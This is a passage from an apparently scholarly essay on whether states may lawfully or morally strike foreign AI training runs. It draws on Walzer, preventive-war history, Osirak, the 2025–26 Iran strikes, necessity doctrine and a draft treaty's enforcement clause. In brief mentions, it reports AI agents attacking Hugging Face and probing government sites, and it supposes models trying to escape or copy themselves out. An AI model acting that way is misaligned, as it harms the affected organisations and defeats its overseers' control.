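Walzer allows one exception to the rules of war that might seem to fit the threat of extinction. He thinks leaders may break these rules, including by deliberately killing innocent people, in what Churchill called a supreme emergency. The danger must be both close and of an extreme kind, so neither a terrible but distant danger nor the close danger of an ordinary military defeat qualifies.

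Walzer's example is Britain between the fall of France in 1940 and the summer of 1942. German armies were winning everywhere, a Nazi victory would have been immeasurably evil, and bombers were Britain's only means of attacking Germany. Their crews could rarely hit anything smaller than a city. According to a 1941 study, only a third of the planes that managed to attack their target dropped their bombs within five miles of it. Walzer thinks the bombing of German cities was defensible during those two years. By July 1942, the Soviet Union and the United States were also fighting Germany, so Britain had other ways to win. He condemns the raids after that point, which killed most of the German civilians who died in British bombing.

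Human extinction is certainly extreme enough, but it's much harder to show that the danger is close. In 1940, anyone with a map could see how far the German army had come, whereas forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive differ by decades. Walzer puts no figure on Britain's chances, but he says the more certain a German victory looked without the bombing, the more justifiable the bombing was. A defender of force could argue that we should measure closeness by how many chances to act remain, not how many months. That would make every large training run a supreme emergency, which is hard to reconcile with the radical limits Walzer wants to place on the exception.

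Walzer also offers the exception to a state that is already fighting a just war, not as a reason to start one. Even then, he thinks leaders who use it take on the guilt of killing innocent people. A government that bombed a data centre on these grounds would be saying that it had to commit a crime, which is a much more troubling defence than saying that the force was proportionate.

Walzer's discussion of Hiroshima adds a further restriction, that a government cannot justify force as the way to avoid harm it is itself threatening to cause. Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, defended the atomic bombs as a way to avoid far greater slaughter. Walzer replies that the United States was itself threatening that slaughter, by planning to invade Japan and continue firebombing its cities until it surrendered unconditionally. The United States could have tried negotiating for something less.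 Similarly, a government may say that it must bomb a rival's data centre because it will otherwise have to rush its own superintelligence to completion, but it could choose to slow down instead.

### Fear of losing control and fear of losing the race

A government that talks this way is mainly afraid that its rival will succeed. We should distinguish this fear from the fear of losing control, because the same news can relieve one and increase the other. If Chinese researchers proved that they could control a superintelligence, the news would relieve an American who feared extinction but horrify one who feared Chinese domination. A convincing warning might persuade China to stop a project that would kill everybody, since it has as much reason as anyone to prevent that, but it has no such reason to stop a project because China is about to win.

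The traditional argument for preventive war is based on fear of domination. Walzer quotes the English philosopher Francis Bacon, who advised rulers to watch that no neighbour grew too strong through conquest or trade, and thought a just fear was a lawful cause of war even if no blow had been struck. Later statesmen argued that a balance of power protected the liberties of Europe, and that fighting before the balance tipped would mean smaller losses than fighting afterwards.

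The most famous example of preventive war began in 1700, when the dying king of Spain left his throne to a grandson of Louis XIV of France. Louis had spent years expanding his territory, and he refused to rule out a union of the two kingdoms, so Britain and its allies went to war to prevent it. In the 1750s, the Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel used this case to work out when preventive war was legitimate, but even he conceded that the allies had been too suspicious.

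One objection is that power is always shifting, so a rule that permits war whenever the balance is in danger would permit war almost continually. Edmund Burke complained in 1760 that the balance of power had caused "innumerable and fruitless wars." No one can do the calculation the argument requires, because it depends on how history would have gone if each war had not been fought. A state can also grow stronger without planning to attack anyone. Walzer thinks Britain should have answered a closer alliance between France and Spain by allying more closely with Austria, and then waited to see what Louis did.

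AI could make waiting seem much more dangerous than it was in 1700. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses the fear that one country will gain a decisive strategic advantage, which would let it get its way in every area of power and keep that position indefinitely. Its rivals would then have no later opportunity to restore the balance. Patell and Guest doubt whether such an advantage is possible, but believing in it is enough to tempt a government to attack. A rival may feel threatened even if a private company is doing the training. The paper cites research showing that Chinese military researchers saw the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built a program to beat the best human players of the board game Go, as an extension of American state power.

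Patell and Guest suggest that the United States try to convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It could, for example, promise this publicly, so that breaking the promise would damage its reputation. But an aggressive government could make the same promise and break it once it had the advantage. Even a sincere government might change its mind once nobody could resist it, or lose an election to people who had made no such promise.

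Patell and Guest think that modest reassurance could be enough to keep a rival from attacking, even if perfect reassurance is impossible. Rivals will probably be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is about to get one, and whether it would use it against them. They may also expect to catch up eventually. Such reassurance would do very little about the fear of losing control of an AI system, because a government can't promise good behaviour from a system it doesn't control.

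A government can also be wrong about how close its rival is. Walzer recalls that a group of scientists, many of them refugees from Europe, urged the United States to build an atomic bomb because they feared Germany would get one first. In November 1944, they learned that German scientists had made little progress. By then the American project was far advanced, and the scientists who had urged it could not decide whether the bomb would be used.

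In his 2004 essay *Preventive War*, the American legal philosopher David Luban rejects a general permission for preventive war because it would make wars too frequent. He would allow a narrower exception, under certain conditions, for a state to act early against a serious threat from a rogue state, whose violent record makes further violence believable. According to the summary of Luban (2016), a Russian translation of the essay's central sections, the exception does not cover threats whose seriousness is unrelated to the deliberate acts of the state that would be attacked.

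This exception gives little support to a strike by either superpower on the other. Each can point to wars the other has fought, but if fighting wars made a country a rogue state, the exception would no longer be narrow. A violent record is also weak evidence of whether a country's engineers can control what they build, so it's much more relevant to the fear of domination than to the fear of losing control. It is debatable whether loss of control involves the right kind of deliberate act, because the owner deliberately starts the run but nobody chooses the outcome that makes it dangerous. On a generous reading, knowingly taking the risk might be enough.

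Rodin raises another problem, which he calls the conspiracy paradox. Suppose a state that declares an intention to attack and actively prepares to do so commits a wrong serious enough to justify attacking it first. A state that announces a policy of preventive strikes and draws up plans for them has done both, so its rivals may attack it. The deterrence that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend depends on this kind of announcement. They could reply that their threat is conditional, and that a rival can avoid being attacked by not racing for superintelligence. But the rival could likewise threaten to strike only if it believes an attack on its data centres is coming. Each side would then have a reason to strike first.

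The Bush administration described its policy after September 2001 as preemption. In his reply to Luban, the philosopher Henry Shue (2005) agrees that "preventive" is the better word, and asks the more practical question of whether the policy made the world safer or more dangerous for the United States. The same question applies to Israel's attack on the Osirak reactor, which people often cite as a preventive strike that worked.

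### The bombing of Osirak

On 7 June 1981, Israeli jets destroyed Osirak, a French-built nuclear reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started up. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Prime Minister Menachem Begin's government said that Iraq intended to use the reactor to make atomic bombs and that Israel was the target.

Israel also argued that this was the last chance to act. The reactor was due to start up within months, and bombing it after that could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. The deadline was therefore the date after which a strike would have done far more harm to civilians, not the date on which Iraq would have a bomb, which was still years away. That is a respectable reason for acting early, but only if a strike was going to be necessary at some point.

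The UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid twelve days later. Resolution 487 called it a clear violation of the UN Charter and noted that Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted international inspections. Many people judged the raid more favourably after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, because they were relieved that Saddam Hussein didn't have a nuclear weapon.

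Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) gives a much less favourable assessment of the raid. Using sources that became available after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, she found that the raid triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. The raid also forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route, and the new programme was grossly inefficient. Even so, a decade later Iraq was on the threshold of being able to make nuclear weapons.

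The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War* summarises her account of the period before the raid. Iraq's nuclear programme lacked direction, its leaders had shown only inconsistent interest in a weapon, and the reactor was poorly designed for producing one. If Iraq had begun making plutonium illegally, its foreign suppliers would probably have stopped sending fuel.

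Defenders of the raid can reply that Iraq might have started a weapons programme anyway, and that the slower route meant it still had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991. Nobody can know how the 1980s would have gone without the attack. But on Braut-Hegghammer's account, the raid led Iraq to replace a visible, half-hearted programme with a hidden and determined one, which only a much larger war stopped. The International Security policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that such strikes can drive a programme underground and give the attacker a false sense of security.

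Israel could also judge the threat better than a government looking at a foreign training run could. Scientists already understood how a reactor can produce plutonium and what a nuclear weapon does. If Braut-Hegghammer is right, Israel still misread how committed Iraq was to building a bomb and how it would react to an attack. A government that bombed a data centre could easily make both mistakes, and might also be wrong about whether the finished model would have been dangerous.

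### Means that governments have not yet exhausted

Necessity doesn't require a government to try hopeless alternatives. Walzer says that measures short of war are preferable whenever they might work as well or nearly as well, and that no general rule can settle how long to try them. In 2026, several such measures were available or already in use.

Developers can pause their own work. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. Before the pause, a swarm of its AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* that OpenAI had paused training again and would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

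These pauses show that alarming behaviour can lead a developer to stop without anyone bombing it. But OpenAI decides when its pause ends, other companies can carry on in the meantime, and a pause in California doesn't stop a run in China. A foreign government would also struggle to check that a company had stopped.

Governments can also talk to each other. On 25 September 2026, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on the technology, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The next exchange was due by November. The channel lets one government ask the other about a run that worries it, although it doesn't limit training or prove that a run is safe. A government that bombed a data centre without first using the channel would find it hard to argue that the attack was necessary.

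It is uncertain whether talks could produce a real halt. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose whether to race or pause, and assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure loosely based on surveys of researchers. The result depends heavily on how bad each state thinks the catastrophe would be compared with the benefit of winning safely. If both think it bad enough, each pauses out of self-interest. If they fear it somewhat less, each pauses only if it trusts the other to do the same, and inspections could help build that trust. If they fear losing the race more than catastrophe, both race, especially when neither has much of a lead. Roussel and colleagues think the room for a mutual pause is limited but growing.

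A strike justified by the risk of losing control of an AI needs strong evidence that the training run endangers everyone, but the same evidence gives the owner a strong reason to stop voluntarily. Force would therefore be necessary mainly against an owner who had seen the evidence and either refused to believe it or was willing to take the risk. Such owners may exist, since people who have invested billions of dollars in a project are good at explaining away its dangers. But a government should at least show them the evidence before attacking.

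A government also can't justify force as necessary if it gave up the alternatives itself. In his interview with Gildea, Rodin accepts that preventing Iran from getting a nuclear weapon is a legitimate aim, but he doubts that the 2026 war against Iran was necessary. An agreement negotiated under President Obama had limited Iran's uranium enrichment and provided for inspections, and the United States could have kept to it. Similarly, a state that walked out of talks on AI could hardly cite the lack of an agreement as proof that only bombing would work.

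Some forceful measures stop well short of an airstrike. In a preface added to his book in 2006, Walzer discusses the containment of Iraq between the 1991 and 2003 wars. The UN imposed an embargo and sent weapons inspectors, while American and allied aircraft patrolled parts of the country. Walzer thinks this kept Iraq from developing weapons and made the 2003 invasion unnecessary. He accepts such preventive force against a brutal regime with a record of aggression or mass murder, because it avoids the unpredictable and often catastrophic consequences of war.

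For AI, the nearest equivalents would be limits on chip sales, compulsory inspections and perhaps a cyberattack that ruins a training run without hurting anyone. Walzer's reasoning doesn't cover a missile strike just because it uses only one missile. If the country attacked has nuclear weapons, even one missile could start the kind of war that containment is meant to avoid.

A strike might still become necessary. Suppose a state had joined a ban, and inspectors then found that it was training a model that had tried to escape. If the state expelled them and kept training despite sanctions and sabotage, few options other than a strike would remain. In 2026, neither such a ban nor international inspectors existed.

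Walzer also blames the failure of containment partly on countries that opposed the invasion of Iraq but did almost nothing to enforce containment themselves. The United States did nearly all the enforcement, which made it easier for an impatient American government to abandon the policy. Countries that object to bombing data centres could avoid repeating this mistake by helping to pay for inspections and refusing to sell chips to anyone who won't allow them.

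## What international law allows, and a draft treaty that would allow more

A government may usually refuse to sell chips to another country, but it may not bomb that country's data centres unless an exception to the general ban on force applies. The exceptions are narrow, and none fits a training run well. That is one reason the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty with its own permission to use force.

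### The ban on force and its exceptions

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, reproduced in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *America's Airstrikes on Iran*, forbids members to threaten or use force against "the territorial integrity or political independence of any state", or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's purposes. On the usual reading, the ban still applies to an attacker who promises not to take land or topple the government.

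The Charter has two exceptions to its ban on force, one of which is force that the Security Council authorises. The Council may act against anything it considers a threat to the peace, even if no one has been attacked. In 2014 it declared the Ebola epidemic in West Africa such a threat, so it could presumably do the same for a training run. But the United States and China are permanent members and can veto any resolution against themselves, so in practice the Council could authorise force only against other countries.

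The other exception is self-defence. Under Article 51, a state may defend itself or an ally "if an armed attack occurs", until the Council has taken the necessary measures, and must report its actions to the Council immediately. A state can also consent to force on its own territory, for example by asking a neighbour for help against armed rebels, but a government that asked for help with a rogue company would be unlikely to need the company bombed.

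Training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. ELDH, a European lawyers' association, makes a similar point about Iran's nuclear programme in its *Statement on the Unlawful Use of Force Against Iran*. It argues that Article 2(4) of the UN Charter would mean very little if a country could be bombed merely for developing or possessing a technological capacity, and that talk of an "existential threat" can't take the place of an armed attack.

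An attack can begin before any weapon is fired, though. The Israeli lawyer Yoram Dinstein argues that the United States could lawfully have sunk the Japanese fleet on its way to Pearl Harbor in 1941, because Japan had already set the attack in motion. A training run could be the first stage of an attack in the same way only if somebody had decided to carry out that attack, as Japan had when it chose a target and sent its ships. Developers who lose control of a model have made no such decision.

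The comparison is closer if a government is training a model to disable a rival's missiles and has already decided to use it. But building a weapon is still different from attacking with it. The International Court of Justice held in the Nicaragua case that a state may arm itself as heavily as it likes unless it has accepted a limit.

The law is less clear on how states could respond to a superintelligence that had escaped and begun wrecking power stations. Many states accept a right of self-defence against terrorist groups acting without a government's orders. They might extend that right to attacks by an AI system, and accept force against the building that housed it. But such a system would exist only after training had succeeded, and the proposals for force are meant to prevent it from being built.

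### The *Caroline* and wider readings of imminence

States that accept self-defence before an attack begins usually trace the right to a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer. In December 1837, it was carrying supplies to Canadian rebels on an island in the Niagara River. British forces crossed to the American bank at night, set the boat on fire and let it drift towards the falls. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation." Even then, its response could not be unreasonable or excessive.

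Read literally, Webster's test rules out nearly every strike on a training run. A run lasts for months, so a foreign government that knows about it has time to protest, threaten sanctions or ask for an inspection. A strike might pass the test if spies reported that a model was about to copy itself out of the building that night, but Webster was writing about defence against people who meant to fight.

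Many lawyers think his formula is too strict for modern weapons. In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, formerly the British Foreign Office's chief lawyer, published a set of principles on self-defence against armed groups such as al-Qaeda. He proposed that a state deciding whether an attack is imminent should consider five things:

- the nature and immediacy of the threat;
- the probability of an attack;
- whether the attack would belong to a continuing pattern of armed activity;
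- its likely scale, and the harm it would do if nobody prevented it;
- whether there will be later chances to act effectively with less harm to bystanders.

The last two factors seem to strongly support using force to stop a training run, since the harm could hardly be greater and there may be no later chance to prevent it. But probability is also on the list, and there is no pattern of armed activity. More importantly, Bethlehem's factors help a government judge whether an armed attack is close, and don't make an accident count as an attack, however large it is. Although government lawyers have cited his principles, states have never adopted them as law.

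In *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity* (2022), Grimal and Pollard, two lawyers at the University of Buckingham, made a much more radical proposal. They argued that the law should let a state use force against a grave threat that is latent but not yet imminent, if a sufficiently advanced AI system has forecast it. They recognise that it is almost impossible to show in 2021 that force is the last resort against an attack expected in 2029. They therefore propose that the AI system work out every move in between, much as a chess program does, and apply the last-resort test to the situation it predicts for 2029. If it finds that acting sooner would do less harm, the state may do so.

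Grimal and Pollard call their conclusion controversial and accept that the law does not generally allow this kind of force. The chess comparison is weak because a chess program has complete information about the rules and the board, while a government may not know what its rival's engineers are doing. It would also be odd to rely on an advanced AI's advice to bomb a data centre when the reason for bombing it is that nobody can control advanced AI. Grimal and Pollard still have in mind a threat of force by an adversary, so even their rule doesn't obviously cover developers who lose control of a model by mistake.

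Article 2(4) forbids threats as well as attacks. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice said that a threat to use force is illegal if the force itself would be illegal in the same circumstances. Yudkowsky's plan and the one by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang both depend on such threats. If bombing would be unlawful, threatening it is also unlawful, even if the threat works and nobody drops a bomb. Vague warnings are harder to judge, because the Court did not settle when a general policy of deterrence amounts to a threat.

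### The strikes on Iran

Israel and the United States attacked Iran in June 2025 and again in February 2026. Their explanations are the most recent test of whether a very grave danger loosens the requirement that the threatened attack be imminent. Iran's nuclear programme is in most ways a stronger case for early force than a training run. The effects of nuclear weapons are well known, Iran had fired hundreds of missiles at Israel in 2024, and its leaders had called for Israel's destruction for decades.

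Israel struck first, on 13 June 2025. In *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025*, its UN ambassador and foreign minister, Danon and Sa'ar (2025), told the Security Council that the threat was "existential and imminent". They said intelligence had shown Iran speeding up secret work on a weapon, that diplomacy had failed, and that this was "the last window of opportunity" to stop it. This is very close to the third premise of the anticipated-harm argument. But Danon and Sa'ar relied on more than the size of the danger. They also cited Iran's missile attacks, its support for armed groups around Israel, and a recent speech in which its supreme leader called Israel a cancerous tumour. An article in Just Security, an online law and security journal, points out that the letters never mention Article 51 or expressly claim self-defence.

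American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June 2025. The United States Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025* (2025) invoked Article 51 of the UN Charter, arguing mainly that the United States was helping to defend Israel. The government said it had exhausted peaceful measures and that it would be catastrophically dangerous to assume Iran would not use a nuclear device.

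Middle East Eye's *Are the US–Israeli strikes on Iran justified under international law?* (2026) quotes Marko Milanovic, a professor of international law at the University of Reading, calling Israel's attack "almost certainly illegal". He distinguishes three positions on self-defence. On the strictest, a state must wait until an attack has happened. On the loosest, it may strike at distant or hypothetical dangers, but nearly all states and lawyers reject this position. The middle position allows force against an imminent attack, though its supporters disagree about what "imminent" means. Some take it to mean that the attack is about to happen. Others take it to mean that the enemy intends to attack and is able to, and that this is the last chance to prevent it.

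Someone defending a strike on a training run would want to use the last of these meanings, because it doesn't depend on how many months remain. But that meaning requires an enemy who intends to attack, and Milanovic thought that nobody had shown such an intent even in Iran's case.

Some lawyers disagreed with him about the June strikes. The Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Legality of Israel's Action Against Iran Under International Law* argues that Israel lawfully answered an imminent attack. *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025), also from the Institute, reaches the opposite conclusion. Lawyers writing in Just Security accepted that force against a threat that is not yet imminent is probably unlawful, and said that evidence of a long-term existential danger from Iran didn't change their view. So the dispute over June was largely about whether an attack was imminent or already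 under way, and much less about whether high enough stakes make imminence unnecessary.

The second attack began on 28 February 2026, while Iran and the United States were negotiating. The United States Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026* (2026) called it the latest stage of an ongoing armed conflict and said that any judgment of imminence must take account of decades of Iranian conduct. The US State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), a longer defence from April, goes further and says that the government does not rely on imminence. It argues that the fighting of June 2025 never legally ended, because neither side had decided to end it and both went on planning for more. It says that a state already at war doesn't have to show before each new operation that another attack is coming.

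This theory doesn't help a government that wants to bomb a data centre in a country with which it is at peace. A footnote in the State Department paper is more relevant. It argues that the last effective opportunity to defend a population from a nuclear attack by a rogue regime would come before the regime had the weapon, and that the right of self-defence can't sensibly require a state to wait until the missile is ready to launch. Defenders of a strike on a training run have been making the same argument about superintelligence. But the footnote concerns a "self-avowedly hostile actor", and the US government chose not to rest its case on the footnote's argument.

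Most international lawyers who commented rejected the American and Israeli case. Milanovic called the February strikes "clearly illegal" and said that attacking during negotiations was hardly a necessary act of defence. Chatham House's *With Iran attacks, President Trump is making the use of force* (2026) argues that neither a hostile posture short of an armed attack nor past provocations permit force. President Trump had warned that Iranian missiles could soon reach America, but Iran was not expected to have missiles with that range for another five to ten years. Asia Pacific Report's *Neither preemptive nor legal* (2026) applied the *Caroline* formula and found that nothing on 28 February met it. Mary Ellen O'Connell of Notre Dame takes the strictest view. According to the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran*, she thinks pre-emptive strikes are always unlawful without the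 Security Council's permission.

*Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026) also dissents, defending the attack and complaining of an echo chamber among academics. But in Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026), the law professors Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen say they had regarded the June operation as part of Israel's defence against a continuing attack by Iran's allies. They found that argument harder to make in February, because there had been ceasefires and the June bombing had set back Iran's nuclear programme.

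Governments were much more forgiving. Shany and Cohen report that Canada and Australia supported the operation within hours, and that Germany and Japan backed its aims without judging its legality. Belgium's foreign minister admitted that the operation did not comply with the law but called it justified for global security. Spain and Italy considered it illegal, China and Russia condemned it, and the African Union condemned both the attack and Iran's response.

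These mild reactions are weak evidence that the law is changing. Unwritten international law changes when enough states act in a new way because they believe the law allows it. A minister who calls an operation illegal but worthwhile is not expressing that belief. Nor was the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, when he said that classifying the events under international law would have "relatively little effect". These governments showed that an attacker may face little political backlash if enough people dislike the victim, but someone who bombed a data centre in a country with many allies could not count on the same response. Silence is also weak evidence of approval, because governments often keep quiet to avoid offending an ally.

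Shany and Cohen discuss two ways to make sense of the gap between lawyers and governments. One is to call an attack illegal but legitimate, as many people did with NATO's war over Kosovo in 1999. The other is to recognize a right of self-preservation, under which the law can't require a state to wait for its own destruction when the Security Council won't act. Israel feared an enemy that had promised to destroy it, and the right would be far wider if it covered every danger that a frightened government believed in, though it is an appealing idea for AI because the Council couldn't act against either of the leading countries. *Aggression, Plain and Simple* (Just Security, 2026), a reply by other lawyers, calls the February attack a war of aggression in clear breach of the Charter.

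The International Court of Justice has come close to this question only once. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, it could not decide whether a state might lawfully use them in self-defence when its survival was at stake. The court left open which weapons a state may use once it is entitled to defend itself, but did not give states a right to use force any earlier.

### The plea of necessity

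International law has a separate doctrine, called necessity, for dangers that nobody intends. It sometimes excuses a state for breaking an international obligation, much as a hiker caught in a blizzard might be excused for breaking into an empty cabin. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles require that the act be the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril, and that it not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state or of the international community. They also bar the plea if the state helped to create the danger, which might exclude a government whose own companies are racing to build a superintelligence.

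Necessity appeals to defenders of a strike because it doesn't require an attacker. In March 1967, the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall and began to spill oil. When other methods failed, British aircraft bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. No government protested, and the International Law Commission later gave the case as an example of necessity. So there is a precedent for bombing civilian property to prevent an accident. But the tanker was a wreck outside any state's territory, its crew had left, and the oil was already coming ashore.

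The leading judgment on the plea of necessity concerns a 1977 agreement between Hungary and Czechoslovakia to build a system of dams on the Danube, at Gabčíkovo and Nagymaros. Hungary stopped work in 1989, saying that the project threatened Budapest's drinking water and the wetlands along the river. In 1997 the International Court of Justice accepted that necessity could excuse a breach of treaty and that protecting the environment could be an essential interest. It also said that a peril could count as imminent "however far off it might be", provided it was already clear that the peril was certain and inevitable. The court rejected Hungary's plea because the dangers it feared were still uncertain and it had other ways to deal with them.

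This reasoning helps anyone who fears a distant catastrophe, because it makes certainty matter more than the date. But certainty is where the evidence about AI is weakest, since none of the surveys' medians came near it. Under the Commission's commentary, which is slightly less strict than the judgment, some uncertainty about the future need not defeat the plea if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril. Repeated independent tests in which a model tried to escape might come near that standard, but a survey of worried researchers would not.

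Even conclusive evidence would not be enough for an airstrike, because necessity can't excuse breaking a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that states may not contract out of it. The ban on aggression is such a norm, and a large attack on another country's data centres would almost certainly violate it. Ago, in his work for the Commission, left open whether necessity might excuse some very limited uses of force on foreign soil, such as stopping a threat about to spread across a border. The Commission never adopted the idea, and it would cover only small, brief operations.

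The plea of necessity is more useful for milder measures. A state might use it to justify breaking a trade agreement to cut off a rival's supply of chips, or perhaps a cyber operation that corrupts a training run without causing physical damage. The state might still owe compensation, because necessity excuses a breach without making it lawful.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states already have a duty to regulate AI that might cause human extinction, based on the precautionary principle and the right to life in human rights law. If they are right, a government that let a reckless run go ahead would be breaking the law, which would give its neighbours grounds for countermeasures, though still not for force. However, they acknowledge that lawyers still debate the exact content of the precautionary principle.

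### What Article XII would permit

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would fill the gap by having its members agree to allow force. Members would ban training above a fixed amount of computation, and Article XII would let them enforce the ban through Protective Actions. The article states that developing superintelligence anywhere would threaten every member. It cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter and adds that the scale and speed of the threat may require pre-emptive action.

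Under the draft treaty, a member could act on "credible evidence" that a state or anyone else was carrying out activities aimed at developing or deploying superintelligence, or imminently intended to. "Imminently" describes how soon the forbidden work would begin, not how soon a catastrophe would follow. A government could therefore bomb a data centre just before a training run that might do no harm for years, if ever.

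The evidence needn't show that the model would be dangerous, either. The treaty's definitions require members to assume that any unauthorised training above the limits is aimed at superintelligence. The main limit is 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took roughly four times as many. If a hospital group exceeded the limits without permission while training a model to read scans, members would have to treat it as an attempt to build a superintelligence. Although a breach is very weak evidence of danger, this assumption makes the rule much easier to apply, because inspectors can count chips and hours but can't measure a model's intentions.

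Protective Actions range from sabotage by computer to seizing chips and destroying hardware or facilities by military means. The draft surrounds them with several safeguards:

- They must be necessary and proportionate, and a last resort. Except in emergencies, members first try measures such as sanctions, freezing assets, refusing visas or appealing to the Security Council.
- They may only prevent superintelligence. Members may not use them as a pretext for changing a regime, taking resources or pursuing wider military aims, and may not permanently occupy or annex territory.
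- The attacker must publish a statement that explains the purpose, names the activities and assets it is targeting, says what would make it stop, and promises to stop then.
- The action ends when the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has ceased, when the owner verifiably gives up or destroys the chips, or when the attacker decides that the threat is over.
- Other members may not treat a measured Protective Action as a provocation or answer it with reprisals or sanctions.
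- The treaty's Executive Council reviews each action afterwards.

Some of these are stricter than anything in the Charter. Article 51 requires a defender to report what it has done, but not to publish its conditions for stopping. The ban on regime change would also have mattered in February 2026, when President Trump told Iranians to take over their government once the bombing was finished.

Other safeguards are looser than they first appear. A government may delay its public statement until "security permits", so one that had secretly corrupted a rival's training run could put off admitting it for a long time. Members must minimise harm to civilians wherever practical, but only "subject to mission requirements". The ordinary law of war forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive, whatever the mission requires. The treaty wouldn't repeal that rule, but including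 it in the text would be safer.

The review is the weakest part. The Executive Council would start with two members, the United States and China, and both would generally have to agree on its decisions. If either carried out a strike, it could presumably block a finding against itself. A smaller country that struck without good reason could face sanctions, extra monitoring or an order to give up its own chips. Treaty members don't need the Council's approval to act, so the review would come after the strike.

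Scher and colleagues hope that settling disputes quickly will persuade members to wait. A member that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the Executive Council calls for an inspection, the member must admit inspectors within 24 hours. These deadlines are short by the standards of arms control, and they leave time to inspect most suspicious sites before anyone launches a missile. But the draft doesn't strictly require members to use this process first, and its drafters admit that no treaty can stop a state from acting when it thinks its safety is at stake.

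The precedents cited for Article XII are UN sanctions on Iran, the Stuxnet computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, the American bombing of Iraq in 1998, and the June 2025 strikes on Iran. The last three show that states have used force to stop dangerous programmes, but not that the force was lawful, and most lawyers think the June strikes were unlawful. The sanctions were lawful, but their authority came from the Security Council rather than from one state's decision to act.

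### A member, a former member and a state that never joined

Suppose a member secretly trains a model above the limit, refuses to admit inspectors and ignores sanctions, and another member bombs the site. The treaty's justification for force is strongest in this case, because the bombed state had agreed to the limit, the inspections and the possibility of force. Members of the African Union made a similar agreement in its founding treaty, which allows the Union to intervene in a member state in cases of genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity.

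Consent given years earlier may not authorise an attack on a government that now objects. Under Article 103 of the Charter, members' duties to the UN prevail over their duties under any other treaty, so Article XII couldn't repeal the ban on force. Its supporters would have to argue that force with consent doesn't breach the ban. Lawyers disagree about that, and the history of such clauses isn't reassuring. When Turkey invaded Cyprus in 1974, it cited a treaty that Cyprus had signed, and its troops are still there. But a member that attacked under Article XII could at least point to a promise that the other side had broken.

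A state that withdraws is a harder case. It must give twelve months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters under supervision. Under the draft, a former member remains subject to Protective Actions. If the state leaves but keeps its chips, it breaks the treaty while still bound by it, and the other members have a real grievance. They could also argue that it accepted the continuing threat of force when it joined. But a former member is a non-party under the draft, and leaving a treaty normally ends a state's duties under it. The right to withdraw isn't worth much if other states may bomb the country for later doing what every non-member is free to do.

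Scher and colleagues cite North Korea as a precedent, because it left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and then faced UN sanctions after its nuclear test in 2006. But the Security Council imposed those sanctions under the UN Charter, which applied to North Korea as a UN member whether or not it had left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Nobody claimed that the treaty's remaining parties could bomb North Korea on their own authority.

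Under a basic rule of treaty law, set down in the 1969 Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations for a state without its consent. The members can promise each other not to complain when one of them bombs a state that hasn't joined, but they can't take away that state's rights under the UN Charter. If they had no right to bomb its data centre before, signing the treaty wouldn't give them one. Announcing that they were ready to do it might also be the kind of threat that the International Court of Justice considers unlawful.

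A missile strike on the territory of a state outside the treaty would be an armed attack, so Article 51 would allow that state to respond with necessary and proportionate force and to ask its allies for help. Milanovic said the same of Iran in February 2026, although he thought Iran had no right to hit neighbouring states that had played no part in the attack. The draft treaty's ban on reprisals binds only members, and only members can use its dispute procedure. A non-member could therefore be bombed under a rule it had rejected and be unable to complain to the body that reviews the strike.

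The members could seek the outsider's consent without asking it to sign the treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest this for Taiwan, which can't easily join treaties. Taiwan has never been able to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a separate state, but it says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits international inspectors to its nuclear sites. A government that made a similar declaration about AI would have accepted the limits on training. If the declaration clearly covered enforcement, the government would perhaps have accepted that too.

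If nearly every state joined the treaty and came to regard large training runs as forbidden to everyone, the limit might eventually become customary international law, which also binds states outside the treaty. A state that had objected from the start could still claim to be exempt. A breach by any other state would justify countermeasures and support a strong case before the Security Council, but it would not by itself be an armed attack.

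## Whether the people who would be harmed have forfeited protection

A government that signs the draft treaty gives up its own right to complain about a Protective Action, but it can't as easily consent to the deaths of the people on the night shift. The fourth premise of the anticipated-harm argument is that these people are liable to the harm a strike would do to them, or else that the attacker may harm them as the lesser evil.

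### Two tests instead of one

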